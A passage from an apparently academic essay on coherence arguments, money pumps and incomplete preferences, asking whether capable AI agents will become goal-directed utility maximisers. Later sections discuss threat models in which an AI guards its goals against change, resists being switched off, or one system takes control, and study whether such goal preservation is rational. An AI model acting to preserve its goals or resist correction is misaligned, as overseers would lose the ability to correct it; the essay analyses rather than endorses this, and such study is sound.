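The same rule applies whatever order we take the carriers in, so on the narrow reading the freight agent faces three requirements. Because it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Because it prefers B to C and C to A, it must prefer B to A. Because it prefers C to A and A to B, it must prefer C to B. Meeting all three would give it the preferences A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A, which is the same circle in the opposite direction, and the broker could reverse the order of the offers. On the wide reading, the agent only has to avoid holding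 all three original preferences together, which it can do by changing one of them.

The wide reading is also easier to defend here than it was for means and ends, where critics objected that dropping an end seems less rational than taking the means. The three preferences between carriers are all attitudes of the same kind, and the circle itself gives no reason to give up one rather than another. The agent has to decide which to give up by considering what its customers need.

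The same is true of preferences that imply numerical values. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can. If Robert spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid this kind of waste, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, at least when the options are small compared with his budget. If he instead cared five times as much about a ten-year-old as about a seventy-year-old, he would need to trade off their lives at a consistent rate, but the argument doesn't determine what that rate should be.

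The requirement may still depend on some view about what is worth caring about. Suppose the freight agent says that it enjoys switching carriers, and that A after three switches is a different outcome from A at the start. Then its preferences no longer form a circle, and it spent the three pence on something it wanted. If agents could always draw such distinctions, no sequence of choices would count against them. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. Broome argued in the 1990s that consistency requirements on preferences are empty without some limits of this kind. These limits rule out very little, but they concern the content of preferences as well as their pattern.

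AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that coherence arguments constrain combinations of behaviour, preferences and beliefs. An observer may be able to invent preferences that make the three payments look sensible, but if the agent doesn't have them, it is still wasting its money.

Money-pump arguments also keep the agent's preferences constant while the offers come in. This makes them fair tests of a set of preferences, but they don't test whether the agent should keep those preferences. If the freight agent notices that it has been paying the broker for nothing, the way to stop losing money is to change its mind about at least one of the carriers.

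## Avoiding losses without a complete or consistent ranking

Completeness requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. An agent can violate this requirement by lacking a preference without being indifferent, and such an agent cannot be maximising expected utility. Completeness can still look too obvious to need an argument, because an agent with two options has to do something, and if it doesn't reliably choose one of them, we might conclude that it is indifferent.

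### Indifference and preferential gaps

EJT uses small improvements to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, the kind of lack of preference that completeness rules out. Suppose you have no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If someone adds a dollar to the first pot, you will prefer it, so you were indifferent before. Now suppose you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If someone adds a dollar to the egg, you may still have no preference. In that case you have a preferential gap between the egg and the album, because if you had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made you prefer the egg.

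We can't tell from a single choice whether someone has a gap or is indifferent, since they may toss a coin either way. This can cause trouble when AI systems learn from human choices. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the system, because they may choose differently the next time they see the same pair.

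One commenter on EJT's post doubted that an advanced AI would have many gaps, because an AI faced with an egg and an album would think for longer and work out which was more valuable. An AI probably would close some gaps this way, but only where there is an answer to find. Others replied that humans are intelligent and have plenty of gaps, and that an AI might copy ours or find that comparing everything with everything else would take too many resources.

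### A loss the agent can avoid

Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose you start with the egg and a dollar, and you know that you will get two offers:

1. You can swap the egg and the dollar for the album.
2. If you do, you can then swap the album for the egg without the dollar.

You have no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, so your preferences permit both swaps. If you make both, you end up with the egg alone when you could have kept the dollar too.

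But your preferences also permit you to refuse either offer. If you refuse the first, you keep the egg and the dollar, and if you refuse the second, you keep the album. Neither outcome is worse than anything else you could have had. The freight agent with circular preferences was in a worse position because it preferred to pay at every step.

EJT proposes avoiding the loss with a simple policy of never choosing anything you consider strictly worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have given up the egg and the dollar, you won't accept the egg alone, so you keep the album.

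This would be less attractive if following the policy sometimes meant choosing something you liked less. EJT proves that it never does, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- It knows in advance which trades it will be offered.
- It can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

Suppose the agent turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with its preferences only by forbidding the one it likes better. Say that it prefers B to C, and that the policy forbids B and so tells it to take C. Then:

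1. The agent prefers A to B, since otherwise the policy would not forbid B.
2. It prefers B to C.
3. By transitivity, it prefers A to C.
4. So B and C are both worse than A.
5. But an agent that knew what was coming would have seen this and taken A, so it would never have reached this choice.

EJT adds that the proof extends easily to larger numbers of options.

Only the last step relies on foresight. An agent that doesn't know what options it will face later can still follow the policy whenever at least one of its current options isn't worse than anything it turned down. Steps 1 to 3 guarantee that it won't have to act against a preference. If all its options are worse than A, it has suffered a loss. EJT attributes such losses to mistaken beliefs, since an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake. However, in the comments, EJT became less convinced that we should assume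 foresight when predicting what advanced AI systems will do.

The policy also had to be changed to handle gambles that turn out badly. Suppose an agent turns down £100 for a coin toss that pays £300 or nothing, and gets nothing. If someone then offers it £90, the original policy forbids taking the money, because £90 is worse than the £100 the agent turned down. When a commenter raised a case like this, EJT restricted the policy to situations in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option.

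### Whether the past should matter

When you get the second offer, you refuse the egg only because you used to have a dollar with it. Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on what can still happen, not on the past, so it can't be irrational to swap the album for the egg. But making both swaps is irrational, and he holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, so the mistake must be accepting the first offer. He concludes that you should never give up an option in order to choose between a worse version of it and something you can't compare with it. He uses this rule to construct another money pump that forces an agent with gaps to take a loss.

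Another commenter objected to the rule with an example. Suppose you have a gap between apples and bananas, meaning you can't compare them. The rule tells you to take a good banana now instead of choosing later between an apple and a slightly worse banana. But you could wait and choose the apple. There might be a tiny risk that you would take the worse banana instead, but given the gap, that risk shouldn't make you prefer the good banana either.

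An agent following EJT's policy uses its past to choose between options only when it has no preference between them, so it doesn't commit the sunk-cost fallacy. People who commit that fallacy, for example by sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, do something they would rather not do.

The argument about AI instead needs the prediction that capable agents will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. EJT finds this doubtful, since remembering those options is what protects agents with gaps from losses. Agents may also have other reasons to let the past guide them. In a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if the driver can tell that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. Once in town, a hitchhiker who considers only what can still happen would rather keep the money and so wouldn't pay, which means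 the driver will leave them in the desert.

As another commenter pointed out, memory takes up resources that an agent might have better uses for. But the agent doesn't have to remember every option it has turned down. If its preferences are transitive, it can forget any option that was worse than another one it turned down.

### Vetoes and missed gains

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent whose ranking has gaps can gain by filling them. They picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can each veto any change.

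Suppose the freight agent cares about delivery times and fuel. It prefers one plan to another only if the plan is better in one of these respects and no worse in the other. It gets two offers to change its routes. The first would save ten hours and burn an extra barrel of fuel. The second would save ten barrels and take an extra hour. Its possible plans are:

| Plan | Hours saved | Barrels saved |
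|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| Accept the first only | 10 | −1 |
| Accept the second only | −1 | 10 |
| Accept both | 9 | 9 |

Suppose one committee member cares only about fuel and another only about time. The fuel member will veto the first offer and the time member will veto the second, so the agent misses a plan that both members prefer. They would do better to agree in advance to accept both offers. But an agent that always accepts such trades is acting as if an hour were worth more than a tenth of a barrel and less than ten barrels. Each such agreement narrows the gaps in its preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the process to lead towards a single utility function. Wentworth thinks an agent without literal subagents would bind itself in the same way, although he said he had not worked through the mathematics.

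Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that the losses come from how the committee chooses, not from the gaps in its ranking. The committee looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it is offered something it prefers. An agent that compared whole plans would rule out refusing both offers, because accepting both is better. It could then pick any of the other three plans without needing an exchange rate between hours and barrels.

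Petersen's rule builds on one that Bradley (2015) proposes in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. His rule eliminates every option that the agent considers worse than another, and then every option it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, is indifferent between B and C, and has a preferential gap between A and C. The agent doesn't prefer anything to C, but the rule eliminates C because the agent considers it exactly as good as B, which was eliminated for being worse than A.

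Petersen applies this to plans and adds that, when several plans remain, the agent should avoid any that was, at an earlier stage, worse than another of them. He proves that an agent following this rule will neither accept a sure loss nor pass up a sure gain, even if its choices involve chance. A commenter asked whether decision trees were too simple to model the real world. Petersen answered that his proofs place no limit on the size of the tree, so they apply to any problem that a tree can represent.

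Chance makes it harder to say what counts as a missed gain. Suppose a coin toss has put the egg in one of two boxes and the album in the other, and someone then adds a dollar to the left box. The left box gives you the same chances of getting the egg or the album as the right, plus a dollar. But however the coin landed, you can't compare the contents of the two boxes, so if you take the right box, you can be sure you won't get something you like less than what is in the left. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that you should still prefer the left box because its prospects are better. If that is correct, an agent with gaps in its preferences must still compare the chances its options offer.

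### Whether the gaps close with use

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on EJT's post, suggested that an agent following the policy would come to look as if it had complete preferences. Each option it turns down limits what it can choose later, so after enough choices its history may determine every choice that its preferences leave open.

EJT accepts that this can happen but thinks it might take a very long time or never happen. If you take the egg over the album, you won't later trade the egg for a slightly damaged album, because that is worse than the album you turned down. But you could still choose either the egg or the album plus a dollar.

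Wentworth's version of the worry is that an agent that picks a plan at the start and follows it behaves, from then on, as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. On his view, Petersen's rule makes the gaps in the agent's preferences close at the very beginning rather than preventing them from closing.

Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once we see it walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. If we put it back at the start, it might go to the water. We also couldn't predict its choices by treating it as indifferent. If it were indifferent, adding an apple to the water would make it choose the water every time, but a mule that can't compare the two might still choose the hay.

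Whether this answers Wentworth depends on what we want to predict. If a single run of choices avoids losses, we can usually find a complete ranking that fits it, at least when no chance is involved, because we can choose the ranking after seeing what the agent did. To that extent the argument from coherence holds. But we couldn't have used that ranking to predict what the agent would do, and another run from the same starting point might fit a different one. A commenter on EJT's post suggested thinking of an agent with gaps in its ranking as one that rolls a die to pick a utility function before each game and then plays by it. EJT thought this sounded right.

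Petersen agrees that preference gaps can effectively close when the agent faces choices it never imagined. Suppose you swap the egg and a dollar for the album, expecting no further offers. If someone then offers you the egg alone for the album, you must refuse to avoid a loss, even though you have no preference between the two. But Petersen proves that this process has a limit. If no chance is involved and the agent's options divide into classes, with each option comparable to all those in its own class and to none outside it, then at least one option in each class will always remain open.

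Many ordinary gaps don't divide options so neatly. You may be unable to compare the egg with the album, but you may well prefer the egg plus a million dollars to the album. The egg plus the million is then comparable to both the egg and the album, which are not comparable to each other, so Petersen's proof doesn't apply. The proof suits an agent designed so that no improvement to an option in one class could make it preferable to an option in another, as in some proposals for getting AI systems to accept being shut down.

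### Judging a series of choices as a whole

EJT's policy applies to each choice separately, taking the past into account. McClennen's resolute agent instead chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. On David Gauthier's version, it does so even if it would prefer something else when it has to act, like the agent that turned down the certain million. Being resolute is much easier for an agent with gaps in its preferences. If you planned to swap the egg for the album and stop there, you have no preference for the egg that could tempt you to go on.

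Resolve can also protect an agent with circular preferences. Warren Quinn described a man with a device that can be set from 0 to 1,000. Each step up pays him money and adds a little pain, and he always prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings. But he prefers no pain and no money at 0 to riches and torture at 1,000. If he follows his preferences one step at a time, he ends up at 1,000.

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou argues that this man's preferences can be rational, but that he would be mistaken to follow them all the way. He can also judge each setting as good, acceptable or terrible. The boundaries between these categories are vague, so no single step takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly in a worse category, and he can't use these judgments to identify a particular point at which to stop. But we can also assess the whole series. Andreou thinks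 rationality requires him not to end up in a worse category when he could have ended up in a better one, so at some point he must refuse a setting that he prefers to his current one.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, agrees that we should assess the whole series but thinks that preferences can guide choice more than Andreou allows. She borrows a rule from tournament theory that forbids choosing a "covered" option. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and to every option that B beats.

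We can test this on the freight agent, which prefers carrier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and which ended up with A and three pence less, an outcome we can call A−. The agent prefers A− only to B, and it prefers A to both B and A−, so A covers A−. None of the three carriers covers another at the original price. For example, the agent prefers C to A, but it prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B. If the agent applies the rule to the whole series of trades, it can end up with any of the carriers, but it will not pay three pence to end up with A.

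This weakens the money-pump argument even against circular preferences, because an agent can have them without being exploited. But to avoid the loss, the agent must turn down at least one trade it would prefer to make, which an agent with gaps in its preferences never has to do under EJT's policy. Revising a circular preference may be simpler than continuing to override it.

Thoma adds that such preferences may need revising because they can be mistaken even by the agent's own standards. We usually begin with what counts for and against each option and form an overall preference only near the end of deliberation, and we can make mistakes along the way. Someone might even come to prefer an option that is worse in one respect and better in none, and Thoma thinks it would be irrational for them to act on that preference. The freight agent began with sensible concerns about price, speed and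 reliability, but its crude rule for combining them made its preferences circular. It can return to those concerns and combine them in a better way.

### Ends that take shape along the way

In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), Sergio Tenenbaum drops the assumption that agents begin with precise preferences and argues that instrumental rationality is about how we pursue ends over time. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, explains why such ends are usually indeterminate. When you set out to build a house, your idea of it is vague. You haven't ruled out every version you would find unacceptable or decided how good the house needs to be. You settle these things as you go, partly in response to difficulties and to your other projects.

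Tenenbaum calls long actions of this kind "gappy" because they include pauses when we do nothing to advance them. (These gaps are unrelated to preferential gaps.) Someone baking a cake may stop to check on the cat, and someone with a policy of exercising regularly can skip a day. Resting on any one day need not be a mistake, but someone who rests every day is not exercising regularly. We therefore have to look at a whole period of time to see whether someone is pursuing such an end well.

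The freight agent could pursue its customers' goodwill in the same way. Suppose its owners tell it to be reliable without saying how many late crates are too many. It can accept a late delivery on Wednesday when the only alternative is an absurdly expensive plane, as long as it delivers on time often enough. It doesn't need to decide in advance exactly how much money each degree of reliability is worth.

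Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory misses irrationality that occurs before a person acts. He thinks a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow but does not intend to register is already incoherent. Tenenbaum can reply that the action of racing began with the decision, followed by a pause. But if the swimmer never does anything towards the race, Brunero argues, there is no action for the pause to be part of. He suggests a modest change to the theory, so that instrumental reasoning can start from intentions about the future as well as from actions.

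Tenenbaum's theory does require an agent to give up at least one of its ends if it realises that it can't achieve them all together. If the freight agent finds that it can't both keep every promised date and stay within its budget, it must abandon at least one of these ends, but the theory does not require it to abandon either one in particular.

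## Whether competence pushes a system towards coherence

The argument that a capable agent must maximise expected utility depends on a prediction that capable agents will avoid sure losses. No account of what rationality requires can establish that prediction. If the freight agent has circular preferences among its three carriers, it will keep paying the broker three pence to end up where it started until something changes the agent. So we need to know what would change it, and how reliably.

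### How an inconsistency might disappear

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, describes three ways agents could become more coherent. An agent may revise its preferences after noticing that they make it waste things it values. The people or training processes that produce agents may make them more consistent while making them more successful. And consistent agents may beat inconsistent ones in competition.

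Developers work hard to make their systems more capable, and they tend to keep, sell and improve the ones that do best. AI systems add to this work, for example by generating training data for their successors. If paying and getting nothing in return makes a system less capable, this work should tend to remove that behavior, even if nobody involved knows what a money pump is.

Grace gives the example of an assistant that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The membership now costs $6 and is worse than the original $5 one. If the assistant wants its owner to have money and a membership, preferably a better one, but weighs these differently in each comparison, its preference for money gives it a reason to change how it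 makes such choices.

Grace thinks the pressure to change depends on what is happening inside the agent. Someone who saw only the assistant's purchases might think it just likes agreeing to things. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the rest, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

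Grace expects an agent that resolves its internal conflicts to remain much like its old self. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably end up valuing a red ball at about twelve, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. This is not a clear example of a conflict, because indifference across a range of prices indicates a preferential gap, which an agent can have without losing anything. Grace also argues that internal conflict is wasteful, as when a company goes through three chief executives with different views and spends much of its effort undoing its own policies. An agent that stops working against itself should therefore pursue its goals more forcefully.

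She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox. She calls this weak evidence about machines, since well-designed computers have quickly matched abilities that took humans that long to acquire. AI Impacts also points out that an agent could draw the wrong lesson from a loss. If every exchange looked good, it might infer that losing the money was good too.

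### What an agent gains by being consistent

Critics of the argument reply that an agent open to exploitation loses nothing unless someone exploits it. To exploit the freight agent, a broker has to know about its circular preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have bookings with all three carriers to trade. If the preferences concerned a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral could profit from them.

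Incoherent preferences can cause losses even when nobody sets out to exploit them. Omohundro's traveller, who has circular preferences among cities, wastes money on tickets even if the ticket sellers don't know about those preferences, and Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes the same point with taxi rides. But losses like this give an agent reason to fix only the inconsistencies it is likely to run into.

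The size of the loss also affects whether the company fixes the problem. If the broker turns up ten times a year, the freight agent loses 30p a year, and nobody will pay an engineer to stop it. The company will want a quick fix if automated brokers take the agent round the circle a million times a day, because it will then lose £30,000 a day. AI systems may also be easier to exploit than people in one respect, since a rival who obtained a system's code could search it for weaknesses.

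Consistent preferences offer little protection against most of the ways people take advantage of each other. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than the person they trade with, and employers can exploit workers who have no other way to earn a living, and all of this can happen to people whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Even if the broker can't get the freight agent to trade in a circle, it can still sell the agent space on a ship that doesn't exist.

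Some successful organisations even have circular preferences. Suppose the freight company's board has three members, who rank three ways of spending this year's money:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse | Trucks | Ship |
| Bob | Trucks | Ship | Warehouse |
| Carol | Ship | Warehouse | Trucks |

Suppose that on a company's three-member board, Alice and Bob prefer trucks to a ship, Bob and Carol prefer a ship to a warehouse, and Carol and Alice prefer a warehouse to trucks. If the board votes by majority on each pair, its preferences are circular, although each member's are consistent. Many boards vote this way even though companies face fierce competition. Democracies also compete with other countries for money and power, yet successive governments can prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Presumably the losses from circular preferences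 are small in practice, or these ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh them.

This evidence is only suggestive, because boards may be avoiding losses rather than putting up with them. A board can refuse to reopen a settled question, which protects it in much the same way as EJT's policy of never accepting something worse than an option one has turned down. But avoiding losses this way would also count against the argument, since competition could then remove the losses without removing the circular preferences.

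### What consistency costs

Making an agent's preferences consistent takes effort that developers could put into something else. The freight company might protect itself better by teaching its agent to read contracts.

If an agent describes the world in enough detail, calculating which option has the highest expected utility also becomes intractable, meaning that the work grows too fast for any realistic computer to finish. An agent that only acts *as if* it had done the calculation faces the same difficulty, because reliably picking the right option would itself solve the problem. The freight agent could simplify by sorting deliveries into "on time" and "late", but it would then treat an hour's delay like a month's. It could also settle for an approximation, and expected utility theory might still describe its behaviour fairly well.

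Thorstad (2021), in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, argues that agents with limited resources must choose between ways of thinking likely to make them coherent and ways likely to make them accurate. In his more recent paper, *The complexity-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, the problem is that a more intelligent agent can notice more differences between its options and care about more of them, which gives its preferences more ways to conflict. Psychologists have observed that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, while humans violate them in various ways. So although greater intelligence helps an agent remove inconsistencies, it may also create new ones.

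An agent that designs its own successor faces a further problem. Suppose the freight agent, which prefers carrier A to B, B to C, and C to A, builds a successor that ranks A first, B second and C third. When the successor has a booking with C, it will pay a penny to switch to A. But the old agent prefers C to A, so by the old agent's standards the successor has paid to make things worse. Whichever of the three preferences the agent reverses, its successor will sometimes pay to give up a carrier the agent preferred.

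This drawback need not be decisive. It arises only if the old agent cares which carrier gets the booking no matter who makes it. Staying inconsistent also has a drawback, because the old agent keeps paying the broker. The agent may also change its mind about what it wants. If it traced its circular preferences to its crude rule of counting criteria and decided that price matters most, it would approve of the successor's payments. But an agent that judges its successor purely by its present preferences has some reason to stay inconsistent.

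Given these drawbacks, we shouldn't expect capable agents to avoid every possible sure loss. It is more plausible that developers and competition will bring them closer to maximising expected utility, mainly in situations they often meet or in which someone is likely to exploit them. Training should have a similar effect, since it most directly shapes behaviour in the kinds of situation it includes.

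### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Even the weaker prediction tells us something only if some behaviour would conflict with it. Imagine a trader who starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. This looks like a plain case of circular preferences. But suppose the trader cares about what it holds at particular times. It gets a utility of 1 from having a banana after the first offer, a carrot after the second and an apple after the third, and nothing from having any other food at those times. If each penny is worth 0.01, its options are:

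| What the trader does | After offer 1 | After offer 2 | After offer 3 | Pennies paid | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every swap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops at the banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Stops at the carrot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Makes all three swaps | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.97 |

The trader does best by making all three swaps. Once we specify when each outcome occurs, the circle in its preferences disappears, just as it did for the freight agent that enjoyed switching carriers.

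Rohin Shah, whose argument Grace sets out to answer, used a construction that works for any behaviour at all. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent in fact does a after h, and 0 otherwise

Over a fixed number of steps, the agent scores 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would score less. (If the agent could extend its life by acting differently once, the definition has to give it 0 for every step from then on.) A robot that lies on the floor twitching maximises a function of this kind, and so does a machine that always picks the option labelled "A".

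This is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Their axioms are mostly about lotteries. Without chance, they require little more than a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories of the world, an agent never faces the same one twice, so we can always make its behaviour fit by ranking the history that happened highest. We can also make behaviour look coherent by attributing unusual beliefs to the agent. For example, almost any purchase of carrots makes sense for a trader who is convinced that the price of carrots is about to rise enormously.

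So if we know only that an AI system will act as if maximising expected utility, we know nothing about what it will do. We can't infer that it will gather resources or resist being switched off, because a twitching robot fits the same description and does neither.

### Putting the content back

Grace answers that coherence can make some behaviour much more likely without making any behaviour impossible. AI systems that have anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or clicks. If they become more consistent, they will probably pursue those things more shrewdly, and will rarely come to want one exact sequence of twitches. Defenders of the coherence argument similarly argue that if training rewards a system for its later results, it will penalise running in circles, so a preference for it is unlikely to survive.

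These are good replies, but they rely on facts about how people build AI systems, which the theorem doesn't supply. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more …* (2025), a LessWrong question about utility maximisers, suggests that the only way to save the claim is to limit which utility functions an agent can have.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) shows what one such limit achieves. It assumes that an agent cares only about the final state of the world and that chance plays no part. Suppose a truck can drive between any two of three depots in an hour, and its driver cares only about where it is at the end of the day. The driver's policy is to stay wherever the truck is. When the truck is at the first depot, the driver could move it to the second but doesn't, so this policy can be the best one only if the first depot is at least as good a place to finish. By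 the same reasoning, the second must be at least as good as the first. This applies to every pair, so the policy can be the best one only if all three depots are equally good.

Unlike Shah's construction, the theorem rules out some behaviour, and it does so without referring to trades or exploiters. But if the driver can also care about what happens during the day, any policy is best for some set of values. The theorem also doesn't show that the driver loses anything by staying put. A driver with preferential gaps between the depots could follow the same policy without ever ending up somewhere worse than a place they had passed up. The proof fails if the driver can be uncertain about where the truck is.

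Other defenders say the coherence argument shows that if a system has goals, expected utility is the right way to model how it pursues them. They say the argument was never meant to prove that capable systems have goals. Omohundro, too, began with systems that try to accomplish something. This reading is sensible, but some who hold it concede that we can infer very little from the model until we limit what the utility function can be about.

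We might find suitable limits by studying how developers train current systems, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. But once we know that much about a system's goals, that knowledge may be more useful than the mathematics. Knowing that the freight agent cares about costs and customers helps us predict what it will do on Wednesday far more than knowing that it maximises expected utility.

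The prospect of sure losses therefore pushes an agent to be consistent where inconsistency is likely to lead to large losses. It doesn't push the agent to care about one thing rather than another. An agent that wants to obey shipping law can be just as consistent as one that wants only profit, and may be no easier for a broker to cheat.

### Whether useful agents need goals about the distant future

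The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), distinguishes preferences about how the world will be after a course of action, usually long after, from preferences that can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. A restaurant customer with the second kind of preference might keep paying to exchange one pizza for another because they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

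There is a good argument that useful agents need at least some preferences about distant outcomes. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023) points out that long projects in a large and surprising world keep going wrong. A system that completes them will probably be one that returns to the same target whatever obstacles it meets. This is a stronger reason to expect goals than the threat of money pumps, because having a goal is part of completing the project.

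Byrnes accepts this argument and expects very powerful AI to have some preferences about the distant future. But he thinks it could have other preferences too, as people do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he considers three reasons why these other preferences might disappear.

One possible pressure towards coherence is competition, since an AI that cares only about results may beat one that also cares how it gets them. Byrnes doubts that this matters much, because he expects a single AI system to end up in control, and it would only need to care about results enough to take control. He notes that John von Neumann cared about things besides results, and thinks a million very fast copies of him could still prevent any rival from appearing. This reply is much weaker if many AI systems go on competing. Byrnes himself said in 2021 that an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of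 them than one that also wants humans to stay in control.

When an AI reflects on its preferences, the ones about results might also crowd out the rest. Byrnes says he hasn't seen a convincing version of this argument. He argues that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend puts all their intelligence into being one, whereas some people picture an AI's other preferences as rules it obeys grudgingly while looking for loopholes. A commenter replied that such preferences are harder to pass on. An AI that objects only to committing murder itself may build a successor without that objection, while one that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same. Byrnes answered that some preferences about the whole course of events carry over. If an AI wants humans to be in control at every moment, and not just at the end, it has reason to build successors that want this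 too.

Byrnes takes the argument from training more seriously. If a training process rewards results, the systems that score best may be those that pursue results by any means. Results are also easier to grade than conduct. The freight company can count its profits every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a shipment was legal. Byrnes thinks this danger is real for the kinds of reward that developers usually use. He hopes they can find rewards that respond to more than outward behaviour. He thinks the human brain develops compassion and respect for norms through such rewards, but he says the science of them is underdeveloped.

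Some useful systems don't need far-reaching goals. Chess programs play far better than any human, yet they consider only legal moves and never try to distract their opponents. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that developers don't need to give AI systems long-term goals that we would be happy to see them pursue to extremes. But an agent that cares about actions as well as outcomes can still be harmful. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible, for as long as possible, would have reason to secure electricity and spare parts.

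Suppose the freight company asks its agent to get a new depot built within three years. The agent will have to want the depot to exist at the end, and to find another supplier whenever one goes bankrupt. But it can also refuse to bribe the planning officer, even if that delays the project. And if the company runs short of money in the second year, an agent that can find new suppliers could also work out that the depot is no longer worth building.

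## Whether an agent must keep its goals over time

If the freight agent decides in the second year that the depot is no longer worth building, it gives up a goal it held only as a means to something else, such as profit or good service. AI theorists expect changes like this. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, and he limits his claim about goal preservation to final goals. The dispute is about whether a capable agent would ever stop caring about profit or service themselves, and whether doing so would be irrational.

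### Why an agent might guard its goals

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers too, because the change would lead it to play less chess. In his 2008 lecture, Omohundro warned that even a subtle change to an agent's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence.

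Bostrom calls the same tendency "goal-content integrity". He thinks it is in one sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as the surviving copies share its goals. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats such claims as parts of a single theory of final and instrumental goals and tests that theory for weaknesses in four ways.

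The argument for goal preservation has five steps:

1. The agent has a final goal that it can still advance in the future.
2. It will do more for this goal in the future if it still has it then.
3. So keeping the goal is a means to achieving it.
4. A capable agent takes the means to its goals.
5. So a capable agent will keep its goal.

Few people dispute the first three lines as claims about what usually happens. Line 4 is harder to accept as stated. On the wide reading of the means-end requirement, an agent can also be coherent by giving up the end instead of taking the means. Also, nobody takes every means that would help.

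### The argument from timing

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler reject the argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so that keeping it is usually a sensible thing to do. They deny that an agent is irrational if it gives the goal up. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
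2. Until it abandons a goal, an agent can take every means that the goal requires.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, the goal is no longer one it has, so it can ignore the means without violating anything.
4. Abandoning the goal is not itself a failure to take a required means.
5. So an agent can abandon a goal without violating means-rationality at any time.

A person may have other reasons to keep a goal. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, and someone whose life goes better when her values are consistent may harm herself by ceasing to care about consistency. Southan, Ward and Semler can accept both points. Omohundro and Bostrom meant their claim to cover almost any capable agent, including one with no moral beliefs or well-being, so they cannot appeal to reasons that only some agents have. They also cannot appeal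 to ends-rationality, since an agent that chooses its ends on the basis of reasons might find reasons to change them.

Line 3 seems right. If the freight agent no longer wants to deliver to Anchorage, we can't accuse it of neglecting the means to that end. The argument therefore depends on line 4, which is about the moment when the agent gives up the goal.

### Marian and the button

Suppose Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows all this, and she doesn't press the button.

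The argument from timing implies that she is never irrational. On the first day she has the goal and paints half the wall. On the second day she stops, but by then she no longer has the goal.

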